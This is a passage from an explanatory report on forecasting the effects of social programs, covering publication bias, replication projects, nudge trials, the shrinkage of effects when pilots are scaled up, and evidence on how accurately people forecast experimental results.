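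Selection can also occur after a study is published. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) describe a trial that sent bedtime reminders to adolescents. The reminders had no significant effect on sleep across all 46 participants, but the estimated effect was 1.18 standard deviations among the 20 who were non-Hispanic and white. The original paper reported the null result for the whole sample. A later meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) included only the subgroup estimate.

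### What the replication projects found

Several large teams have measured the shrinkage by repeating published studies. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the originals and 36% of the replications, and the average effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The 39% success rate given by The New York Times (2026) is the share of replications that the replicators judged successful.

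Economics did somewhat better. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals and replicated 11. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), they replicated 13 out of 21. The effects in the second project averaged about half the size of the originals, but the team estimated that the real effects averaged 71% of their original size. The average therefore fell both because some effects didn't exist and because the real ones were smaller than first reported.

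*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 psychological findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. The median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15 SD, the steepest drop of any of these projects. Klein and colleagues did not choose the findings at random, so the drop may not be typical of psychology.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a program of the American defense research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About half of the papers (49%) replicated, while 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell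 from 0.25 to 0.10, which is equivalent to a fall from about 0.52 to 0.20 SD in a comparison of two equal-sized groups.

| Project | Originals tested | Significant in the same direction | Replicated ÷ original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 0.49 |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 economics experiments | 61% | 0.66 |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 experiments in *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | about 0.5 |
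| *Many Labs 2* (2018) | 28 psychology findings | 54% | 0.25 |
| SCORE (Tyner and colleagues) | 164 papers in six disciplines | 49% | 0.42 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because some use averages and others medians, and some use correlations and others SD units. The success rates also depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their replications and got rates from 29% to 75%.

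A failed replication doesn't show that the true effect is zero. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original. If the true effect were two fifths of that size, the median replication would have about a 45% chance of a significant result. A success rate of one half is therefore compatible with a literature in which most effects are real but the published estimates are much too large.

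Shrinkage also varied within SCORE. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when replicators collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing data that the original study had not used. The two kinds of replication succeeded about equally often. Education had the highest success rate, at 63%, and its median correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.11. These results are mildly encouraging for forecasts of school programs, but they cover just 13 papers, and replicators tested most of those with existing data.

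The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, got a very different result. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, with the same sign, when other teams varied the analysis. The median reanalyzed effect was 99% of the original. But the teams mostly reanalyzed the original data, and most of the studies were not experiments. Reanalysis can expose coding errors and results that depend on a particular choice of method, but it can't remove chance error in the original sample. In the worked example, reanalyzing the published trials would give 0.127 SD again.

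### Nudges in journals and in government

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares the published literature on nudges with a complete record of trials, whereas replication projects compare one study with another. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. Typical examples are reminders, simpler letters and messages about what other people do.

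The complete record came from two American "nudge units," which test such ideas with government agencies. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with the federal government, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial they had run since 2015, most of which had never appeared in a paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with published trials from two earlier reviews. From both groups, they kept only randomized trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. They excluded trials of financial incentives and of changes to defaults (what happens if a person does nothing).

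| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect (percentage points) | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The average nudge published in journals had six times the effect of the average nudge run by governments. The average government nudge still had an effect clearly above zero. It raised take-up by 8% relative to baseline, which may well be worthwhile, since sending another email or rewording a letter costs almost nothing.

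The published trials show clear signs of selection for significant results. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant result in each paper. It cleared the significance threshold by less than one standard error in nine papers and missed it by less than one standard error in only two. The nudge units' trials show no such jump at the threshold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated from this pattern and the spread of the estimates that a trial with no significant results was only a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with at least one.

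Without that selection, they estimated, the published nudges would have averaged 3.9 percentage points. That is 45% of the published figure, close to the ratios in the replication projects. The share of the gap that selection explains is

(8.7 − 3.9) ÷ (8.7 − 1.4) ≈ 66%

This share is uncertain, with a standard error of 26 percentage points. When DellaVigna and Linos also allowed for the kinds of nudges in each group, selection explained 77% of the gap and the nudges' characteristics about 20%. For instance, academics delivered 28% of their nudges in person, compared with 1% in the nudge units, and in-person nudges had larger effects. The nudge unit trials that involved university faculty had an average effect of 1.0 percentage points, so a lack of academic expertise in government doesn't seem to explain the gap.

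Small trials give noisy results, but they bias the average published effect only when those results affect what gets published. In simulations with the fitted model, the nudge units' average stayed at 1.4 points when their samples were as small as the academics' but they still reported everything. Selection as strong as the journals' raised the average to 2.4 points with the units' actual sample sizes, and to 3.4 with the smaller samples.

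Some of the published effects were wrong. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson checked the largest ones. The top three came from a Swedish supermarket where staff told shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands apparently tripled their share of banana sales, from 25% to 76%, but the comparison was with the previous week's sales rather than a randomized control group. The fourth largest effect came from a researcher whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct. The seventh was a 27-point difference between school cafeterias, but about 22 points of that difference existed before the experiment began.

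DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the larger half of the published effects and found only one more study that might need to be excluded. Without the faulty studies, the published average falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points. This removes almost a third of the gap between the published studies and the nudge units, so the original estimate of how much of the gap selection explains is less certain. The published average is still more than four times the nudge units' average.

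### The dispute over the average nudge

In the same month as *RCTs to Scale*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) published a larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging*, which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 SD. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that the true average might be 0.31 SD if the bias was moderate, or 0.08 SD if it was severe. But their headline result and most of their analysis used the uncorrected figure.

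Two replies in the same journal reanalyzed the data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. The average effect fell to 0.04 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. It was 0.00 for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for reminders and other assistance. For changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12 SD, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.43. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections, which gave averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 SD.

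The title of the first reply suggests a stronger conclusion than its analysis supports. Across all nudges, the data were about equally compatible with an average effect of zero and one above zero. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. Effects also varied widely after the correction, and 21.5% were still above 0.3 SD.

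Simmons and colleagues argue that an average over such different interventions has no meaning, with or without a correction. The largest effect among the food "nudges" in the data, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, which led customers to eat more. One of the corrected estimates also implies that every financial nudge has an effect of exactly zero, which Simmons and colleagues find implausible because that category includes defaults for car insurance.

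The pasta result also shows how SD units can mislead. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which made the SD unusually small. The effect was about 0.80 SD when measured by calories in the whole meal.

The same post attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive, with many near zero and a long tail of large ones. A symmetric curve centered near zero can fit this pattern only if almost half of all nudges backfire and researchers left most of those results unpublished. But the data fit equally well if few nudges backfire, most do very little and a few do a lot. Using a method without this assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 SD for positive results, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

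This is a good reason to distrust a corrected average of exactly zero. But a forecaster can't rely on the figure of 0.37 SD, because nobody knows before a trial whether its result will be positive. The nudge units' complete record is better evidence, since it needs no correction for missing results. At their average take-up of 17.3%, the SD of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.38, so an effect of 1.4 percentage points is about 0.04 SD. That matches the corrected average of Maier and colleagues. The effects are also as lopsided as Replication Index suggests. In DellaVigna and Linos's model, 78% of the trials come from a group with an average effect of 0.35 percentage points, and the rest come from a group with an average of 5.1.

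A forecast for an ordinary government letter or email should start near 0.04 SD, not 0.43 SD, and allow some chance of a much larger effect. The nudge units' record provides little evidence about defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos excluded.

Later reviews also find small averages after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The corrected average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for climate-related behavior in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

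### When to discount a program trial

Most of the replication ratios come from laboratory and survey findings, and they depend on how strongly journals selected those findings and how small the studies were. Trials of social programs may differ in both respects, so the ratios don't justify halving every published effect from such trials.

The average effect of 0.06 SD in the education trials already includes the failures, so multiplying it by SCORE's ratio of 0.42, which gives 0.025 SD, would correct for a bias the average doesn't have. Laboratory effects are also larger to begin with. The median SCORE effect after replication was about 0.20 SD, more than three times the average in the education trials. A forecaster who halves a laboratory result may therefore still expect far too much of a school program.

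Preregistration, in which researchers record their planned outcomes and analysis before they see the data, limits flexible analysis but doesn't guarantee that a null result gets published. A large preregistered trial still needs little discount, because in the worked example selection inflates the estimated effect from a trial of 10,000 people by only about a tenth. A significant result from an unregistered trial of 400 people may need to be discounted by far more than half.

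An average ratio can also be wrong for almost every individual study. If half of a set of published effects are real and correctly measured and the other half have a true effect of zero, the average replication ratio is 0.5, even though no single effect shrinks by half.

The nudge units recorded their trials' results whatever they showed, so the published trials can be compared directly with the full set. Of the 126 trials, 16 later became academic papers. The average effect in those papers was 0.97 percentage points, below the 1.4 points for all the trials, so halving the published figure would have underestimated the overall average.

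## From trials to national programs and sweeping change

An unbiased trial measures what a program did in the places that took part, with the staff who ran it there. A government that expands the program has to reach other places and hire other staff, and a large program can also change wages, prices and politics. Researchers who follow programs from pilot to expansion usually find that the effects shrink, for reasons that differ from case to case, though some effects grow.

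### Trials in favorable places

The company Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had introduced these reports in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used this unusually long series to test how well the first trials predicted the later ones.

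At the first ten sites, the reports cut electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott adjusted this figure for differences between early and later customers, such as how they heat their homes, and predicted an average cut of about 1.7% or 1.9%, depending on the method, at the other 101 sites. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions were a third to a half too high. In a national program, the error would overstate first-year electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million. Allcott's predictions for individual later sites had no correlation with the results.

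The results from the first sites were a poor guide to the rest of the country. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the reports first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with heavy users of electricity, who cut back more than other customers, and reached the rest later. Before Opower's trials, academic researchers had hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times those at Opower's first ten sites.

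Other fields have similar problems. When the US government wanted a national trial of its job training program in the 1980s, researchers approached 200 training sites, and 16 agreed to take part. In medicine, two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates at other hospitals were significantly higher, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

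The bias can also run the other way, because an organization keen to test new ideas may already run several good programs, which leaves less for the next one to improve. Allcott still found that trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

### From a charity to a government

Many poor countries hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, with lower pay than civil servants and no job security. Trials in several countries had found that these teachers raise test scores at low cost. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a government could get the same result. Of 192 schools across Kenya, 64 received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 received one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 received none.

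The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 SD. The ministry's teachers had identical contracts, but their effect was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between the teachers themselves explained little of the gap.

Part of the explanation seems to be political. Four months after the pilot began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide for about half the average civil-service salary. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for the contract teachers. Fixed-term contracts motivate teachers who expect to lose their jobs for poor work, and the union's campaign weakened that expectation. Bold and colleagues found signs of this only among the ministry's teachers, although they call the evidence tentative. A charity that employs 64 teachers is unlikely to provoke such a campaign, so a small trial would miss the effect.

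The ministry also paid its teachers later and visited their schools less often. Of these, only late pay was correlated with smaller gains in test scores.

Some versions of the program did much better than others. Scores rose by 0.4 SD where teachers received higher pay and the parents' committees overseeing them received training, although few schools tested each version. The government adopted none of the more successful versions for its national program. A forecaster therefore has to predict both which version a government will choose and how well it will work. Governments do sometimes deliver programs successfully, and Bold and colleagues mention large deworming campaigns as an example.

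### Too few experienced teachers

In 1996, California began paying schools to cut classes in the early grades from about 30 students to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The model was Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned students to smaller or larger classes. Educators and policymakers expected large gains in achievement (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002, *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement*).

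The Tennessee experiment compared small and large classes with teachers of similar quality. California needed 25,000 more teachers within two years, and many of those it hired had no experience or certification. Experienced teachers also left schools in poor parts of Los Angeles for new posts in richer areas.

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated the two effects separately. Ten fewer students per class raised a school's average score by 0.10 SD in math and 0.06 SD in reading. Having a first-year teacher, compared with one who had taught for at least two years, lowered it by 0.10 SD in math and 0.07 SD in reading. A student who moved to a smaller class with a new teacher would therefore have gained almost nothing. (School averages vary less than students' scores, so these effects would be smaller in the units of the tutoring trials.)

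The loss to a whole school depends on how many of its teachers are new. If the reform raised the share of first-year teachers by 20 percentage points, the average math score would fall by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, a fifth of the gain from smaller classes. The loss was also temporary, because the share of inexperienced teachers almost returned to its earlier level within a few years. A forecast of such a reform's benefit should therefore be lower for the second year than for the sixth.

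### Jobs taken from other people

In 2007, the French government began paying private agencies to give intensive job counseling to young graduates who could not find stable work. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized evaluations, a team tested the program on nearly 30,000 job seekers in 235 areas. The team varied the share of eligible people who were offered counseling, from none in some areas to all in others.

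After eight months, people who received an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than people in the same areas who did not. An ordinary trial would have reported this as the program's effect. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas with no program. In the most competitive job markets, the gap was 7.7 points. The counseled job seekers had apparently taken jobs that others would have found. Compared with people in areas without the program, those who received an offer gained only

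2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points

Displacement makes an ordinary trial overstate a program's benefit because the measured effect includes the control group's loss. If half of the eligible people in an area received an offer, the estimated gain of 0.4 points for them and loss of 2.1 points for the others would imply an average change of (0.4 − 2.1) ÷ 2, or about −0.9 points. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) concludes more cautiously that the program had very little net benefit. The 2.5-point advantage of people who received an offer over those who didn't had disappeared after a year.

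The same problem can arise wherever people compete for a limited number of places. Tutoring one student in fractions takes nothing away from other students, but if it also gets that student into a selective college, someone else may lose the place.

### A pilot that faded in Bangladesh

Poor families in northern Bangladesh often go hungry in the months before the main harvest. Many could earn money elsewhere in the country, but some can't afford the trip. In 2008, researchers offered households a loan or grant of about $9 if a member migrated for work. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), the offer raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36% to 58%, and spending among beneficiaries rose by 30–35%. Migration remained 8 to 10 percentage points higher one and three years later.

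The charity Evidence Action then expanded the program to more than 150,000 households a year through a local microfinance lender. IGC (2019), a research center that supported the project, reported no effect in the 2017 round. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the loans raised migration in 2018 by 12 percentage points in the original districts, compared with 25 to 40 points in two pilot rounds. The loans had no effect in neighboring districts that were new to the program.

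Mitchell and colleagues first checked whether migrants were competing for the same jobs, as in France. They left some villages without loans in areas where most villages had them. Migration from those villages rose slightly, so the program had not crowded people out. Changes in the population since the pilots didn't explain the decline either.

They put much of the blame on the incentives of the loan officers, whose employer judged them by how many loans they made. In a hypothetical group of 100 households, 35 would send a migrant anyway, 30 would do so only with a loan, and 35 never would. A pilot that reaches all of them would raise migration by 30 percentage points. If loan officers can make only 50 loans and start with the 35 households that already plan to travel, they have 15 loans left, and migration rises by at most 15 points. The lender's records would not show this shortfall if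 every borrower migrated.

The evidence fits this account. Only about half of the households that should have received an offer in 2018 remembered one, and households with a history of migration were more likely to remember. The share of households with loans was about the same as in the pilots, so monitoring the program by counting loans would have missed the problem. The failure in the new districts is harder to explain, because the people there had similar incomes, education and migration histories.

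### Wider effects that add to the benefit

Effects on people who don't receive an intervention can also be good. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomized which villages received the money and how many villages received it in each wider area.

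The recipients spent much of the money nearby, which raised local businesses' revenue and the wages they paid. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were consuming 13% more, a gain about as large as the recipients' own at that point. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers added about $2.50 to the local economy. A trial that used the recipients' neighbors as its control group would have missed most of the gain, because the neighbors gained too.

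The figure of $2.50 may not hold for a national program. The money came from foreign donors, whereas a government would have to raise it through taxes or borrowing. The payments were over 15% of local output in the peak year, but tiny relative to Kenya's economy. Egger and colleagues suspect that local businesses could meet the extra demand cheaply because many had time to spare. The average non-farm business served about two customers an hour. A national program might use up that spare capacity and push up prices.

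California's smaller classes also had a benefit that the Tennessee experiment could not have detected. They attracted students from private schools, about 37,500 in a given year. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimate that smaller classes raised math scores in public schools by 0.11 SD directly and that the new students raised them by a further 0.16 SD. Part of that second gain reflects the newcomers' own higher scores, but Gilraine and colleagues attribute well over half of it to the newcomers' influence on their classmates. By the same logic, the students who stayed in private schools may have learned less once these classmates left.

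An earlier state-funded evaluation had found that the reform had little effect on achievement. California held no statewide tests until after the reform began, so there was no baseline. The results needed to check a forecast about a sweeping reform can still be in dispute decades later.

### The case for starting from trials

Each of these expansions followed a test of a similar program. Sweeping change means reforming a whole society's rules, institutions or incentives, for example by introducing a new tax system or ending private schooling. Usually no trial has tested anything like it, so a forecaster has to decide whether the record of ordinary programs is a useful starting point.

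One reason to use it is that social systems often counteract attempts to change them. In France, employers filled much the same jobs with different people. In Kenya, a union resisted a threat to its members' pay. Stevenson attributes the weak record of criminal justice programs to conditions that persist after the programs end. If carefully run programs for a few hundred willing people seldom achieve much, a reform that depends on unwilling people and busy officials could easily do worse.

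Large plans also have more ways to fail. Suppose a small program needs three things to go right, and each has an independent 90% chance. The program then has a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of working. A national reform that also needs a new law, trained staff, a working computer system and continued funding has seven such requirements, so its chance falls to 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

This arithmetic assumes that every part is necessary. Some large reforms address a problem in several ways at once, and any one of them may be enough. If three independent approaches each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. A larger plan is therefore riskier only if its parts need each other to work.

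### The case against

The trials are a biased sample, as Rossi's zinc law suggests. Researchers can justify withholding a program from a control group only if they don't know whether it works, which excludes the policies with the most obvious benefits. Most trials also test a small addition to existing services, and the first clinic in a district may do far more good than the fifth.

Trials also leave most institutions as they are. A trial of a new textbook doesn't change the national exam, the way schools hire teachers or what employers look for. If those are the main obstacles to learning, the textbook will fail, but a reform that removed the obstacles might succeed. Stevenson's explanation is therefore a reason to expect little from limited programs, but it doesn't predict what would happen if those conditions changed.

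Some reforms work only because they change everyone's incentives. If a few hundred drivers in an experiment had to pay a carbon tax, they might drive a little less, but no manufacturer would design a different car for them and no city would build a new bus line. Those responses could account for most of the benefit of a national tax, and the experiment can't measure them. The trials in France and Kenya got around part of this problem by randomizing whole areas. A change to a country's tax system can't be tested that way because there would be no comparable untreated country.

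Jeffrey Liebman argues in Vital City that evaluators put too much effort into rigorous estimates of narrow interventions. He wants many more tests of systemic changes, even if researchers can evaluate them only with weaker methods such as before-and-after comparisons.

These are all reasons to doubt that the average effect in trials applies to sweeping change. They don't imply that the effect of sweeping change is larger, or even positive. A forecaster needs evidence about large policies to judge its size and direction.

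### What large policies have achieved

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, compared 133 American policies from the past half century, from small preschool programs to national tax cuts. For each policy, they calculated

benefit per net dollar = what recipients would pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government

The net cost is the initial spending minus any later savings and extra tax revenue. A cash transfer that changes nobody's behavior scores 1, because recipients value a dollar at a dollar. A program that costs $1 and is worth $1 to its recipients scores 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 if the government later recovers 80 cents. A policy that recovers its whole cost has an infinite score.

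| Policies | Benefit per net dollar |
|---|---|
| Health and education of low-income children | above 5 on average |
| Health insurance for adults | 0.40 to 1.63 |
| Job training for adults over 23 | 0.44 to 1.48 |
| Housing vouchers and food stamps | 0.65 to 1.04 |
| Tax credits and cash welfare for low-income households | below 0 to 1.20 |

The best evidence against a forecast of zero benefit comes from public health insurance. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser examined four major expansions of coverage for children. On average, the government got back $1.78 for every dollar it spent, because the children paid more tax as adults and needed less public support. Three of the four expansions paid for themselves. These were large-scale policies, so the estimates need no adjustment for expansion from a pilot. The money took decades to come back, so a short trial would have missed most of it.

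The evidence on food stamps is less settled. They score close to cash in the table, but children who grow up with better food may earn more later, and estimates of that effect are imprecise. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculate that a government deciding whether to spend another dollar on food stamps should be willing to pay 24 cents for a more precise long-run estimate.

A high score doesn't always mean a large effect. Perry Preschool, a small program from the 1960s, scores about 44, mainly because its net cost was so low. The government recovered 92% of what it spent, so participants gained about 44 × 0.08 = $3.50 for each dollar initially spent, which is still an excellent result.

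A score near 1 is also not comparable to a treatment effect of zero, because recipients of a cash program still have the cash even if the program changes nothing else. Many large policies mainly give people money or services, and that part of their benefit is fairly predictable. The record of small effects in trials is more relevant to forecasting any further changes in people's behavior.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser selected these 133 policies from those that researchers had studied in enough detail, so they are not a random sample of reforms. The sample also leaves out infrastructure, environmental policy and measures to stabilize the economy. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found that estimates of effects on children were 3.7 times as likely to be published if positive and significant. Correcting for this slightly lowered the scores of children's education programs, but policies for children still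 scored higher than policies for adults.

It does include some reforms that work by changing incentives, namely cuts in the top rate of income tax. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's best estimate is that the 1981 cut from 70% to 50% paid for itself, which gives it an infinite score, but the 95% interval starts at 0.94, slightly worse than handing out cash. The estimate for a 2013 tax change was 1.16. The results also depend heavily on which study of taxpayers' behavior one uses. Incentive reforms may therefore have very large benefits, but even careful research after the fact can fail to rule out most of the range of possible values.

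### Forecasts for public projects

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser measured results without comparing them with earlier forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, and colleagues made that comparison for public construction. *Study*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, describes their data on 2,062 projects from 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. Planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project.

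Part of that error comes from costs, which exceeded forecasts by an average of 24% for highways and 85% for dams. Benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 34% for rail projects and 58% for bus rapid transit. A 34% shortfall means that planners forecast about 50% more benefit than they got (100 ÷ 66 ≈ 1.5). If costs also ran 40% over, a project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2 would end up with 2 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40 = 0.94, so its costs would exceed its benefits.

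Forecasts of benefits were fairly accurate for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants. Size alone therefore doesn't make a forecast too high, since a power plant is as big a project as many rail lines are. In about a fifth of cases, unexpectedly high benefits more than made up for higher costs. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost far more than planned, but its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90%. The averages for benefits are uncertain because most project types had few cases with data.

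Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame optimism and other psychological biases, but selection could produce some of the same pattern even if planners were unbiased. If governments build the projects with the highest forecasts, they will tend to pick those whose benefits planners happened to overestimate, much as journals tend to pick lucky results. Either way, a forecast that helped win approval for a project is likely to be too high.

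### Reforms that did harm

A forecast of zero benefit can be too optimistic. In the American income guarantee experiments, recipients' children earned less as adults. Partly for that reason, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser give the policy a score of −0.01, so they estimate that the families gained nothing overall from the money.

A popular reform can also have harmful side effects. To stay under California's class-size limit of 20 students, some schools put students from different grades in one class, and Jepsen and Rivkin cite research finding that this lowered achievement.

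Sometimes it is unclear even whether a program helped or harmed people. American states tested welfare reforms in 27 large randomized trials with more than 100,000 families. The reforms offered help with finding work but also cut payments to people who broke the rules. Researchers measured the effects on employment and government budgets well, yet Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could not tell whether the families were better or worse off.

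The worst sweeping changes have done far more harm than anything in the trial record. China's Great Leap Forward, which forced farmers into communes from 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. About twenty years later, the government let families farm for themselves again, and harvests rose sharply. Both reforms changed the incentives of hundreds of millions of people, and an average effect of 0.06 SD would have been a useless forecast for either.

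### What a forecaster can carry over

A forecaster can use past trials to set both a central estimate and a range for the effect of expanding a tested program. Results from large trials under ordinary management are the best guide. The forecaster should then ask who will run the program, whether there are enough staff, and whether participants will gain at other people's expense. Because of the Kenyan cash transfers, the range should also allow for a larger effect.

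For a large policy of a familiar kind, the center of the forecast should come from similar policies. A forecaster who applied the 0.06 SD effect from education trials to children's health insurance would ignore much better evidence from similar policies. Likewise, past rail projects are a better guide to a new rail line than trials or power plants are.

For a reform with no close precedent, the trial record is mainly useful as a warning that plausible plans often fail. Forecasters can't take their central estimate from it, because nobody knows whether such reforms do better or worse on average than ordinary programs. The spread of trial results is also too narrow to use as the forecast's range, as the Chinese reforms show.

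Many reforms fall between these cases. Suppose a forecaster thinks a school reform has a 70% chance of behaving like the programs in the education trials, with an average effect of 0.06 SD and a spread of 0.09, and a 30% chance of being something new, with an average of zero and a spread of 0.30. The combined average is 0.7 × 0.06 ≈ 0.04 SD, close to the trial average, but the combined spread is about 0.18 SD, twice that of the trials. With these numbers, the forecaster's doubt about the reference class hardly changes the best guess but should make the interval much wider.

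Splitting a reform into parts also helps. A national income guarantee would give people money, which they value at roughly its face amount. It would affect how much they work, which trials have measured on a small scale. It would also affect wages, prices and taxes across the country, where the evidence is thinnest. A forecaster can be fairly precise about the first part but should give the last a wide range that includes harm.

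## How well people forecast program effects

Officials often have to choose a program before anyone has run a relevant trial, so they rely on what they or their advisers expect it to do. Vivalt notes that in such cases, AI forecasts only need to improve on human ones to be useful. Human forecasters are fairly good at telling which treatments will have larger effects, but they usually overestimate them.

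### Forecasts from 100 projects

The largest record comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask other people to predict their results. Recent questions concern cash grants to small businesses in Iraq, office days for remote workers in Turkey, and ways to raise voter turnout. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, which according to the platform came from more than 4,700 people.

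On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects. In a Bluesky thread about the paper, Vivalt advises anyone who uses such forecasts to shrink the effect sizes by about half, so a forecast of 0.20 SD would become 0.10 SD. But the average forecast was also quite predictive of the actual effect, so the forecasters as a group put most treatments in roughly the right order.

Part of the overestimate may come from the way researchers ask for forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected predictions for three planned development studies and randomly varied the answer format. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the response slider covered a wider range.

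### Confidence and expertise

Forecasters who were more confident in their answers were less accurate, the opposite of what most earlier research had found. DellaVigna and Vivalt could explain this result because they could follow individuals across projects. Some people are persistently overconfident, while the better forecasters tend to be less sure of themselves. Comparing forecasts made by the same person, Vivalt finds that the more confident ones are slightly more accurate.

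An invented example shows how both can be true. Ann's average error is 0.05 SD when she is confident and 0.07 when she isn't. Bob's is 0.15 when he is confident and 0.17 when he isn't. Ann is confident about two forecasts out of ten, and Bob about eight out of ten. The average error of all their confident forecasts is

(2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.15) ÷ 10 = 0.13 SD

and that of their unsure forecasts is 0.09 SD. The confident forecasts are worse because most of them are Bob's. Someone with a single forecast from a stranger should therefore take no comfort from the stranger's confidence.

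Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but only slightly, according to the abstract of DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025). Expertise in the study's field didn't help. Past accuracy is a better guide, because people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. A paid panel of regular forecasters was also more accurate than other forecasters, but practice alone did not improve accuracy.

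DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found similar results in an earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results*. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull online task under 15 different incentives. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or a more relevant field were no more accurate than the others. The experts predicted the size of the results more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

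### Scientists against simple rules

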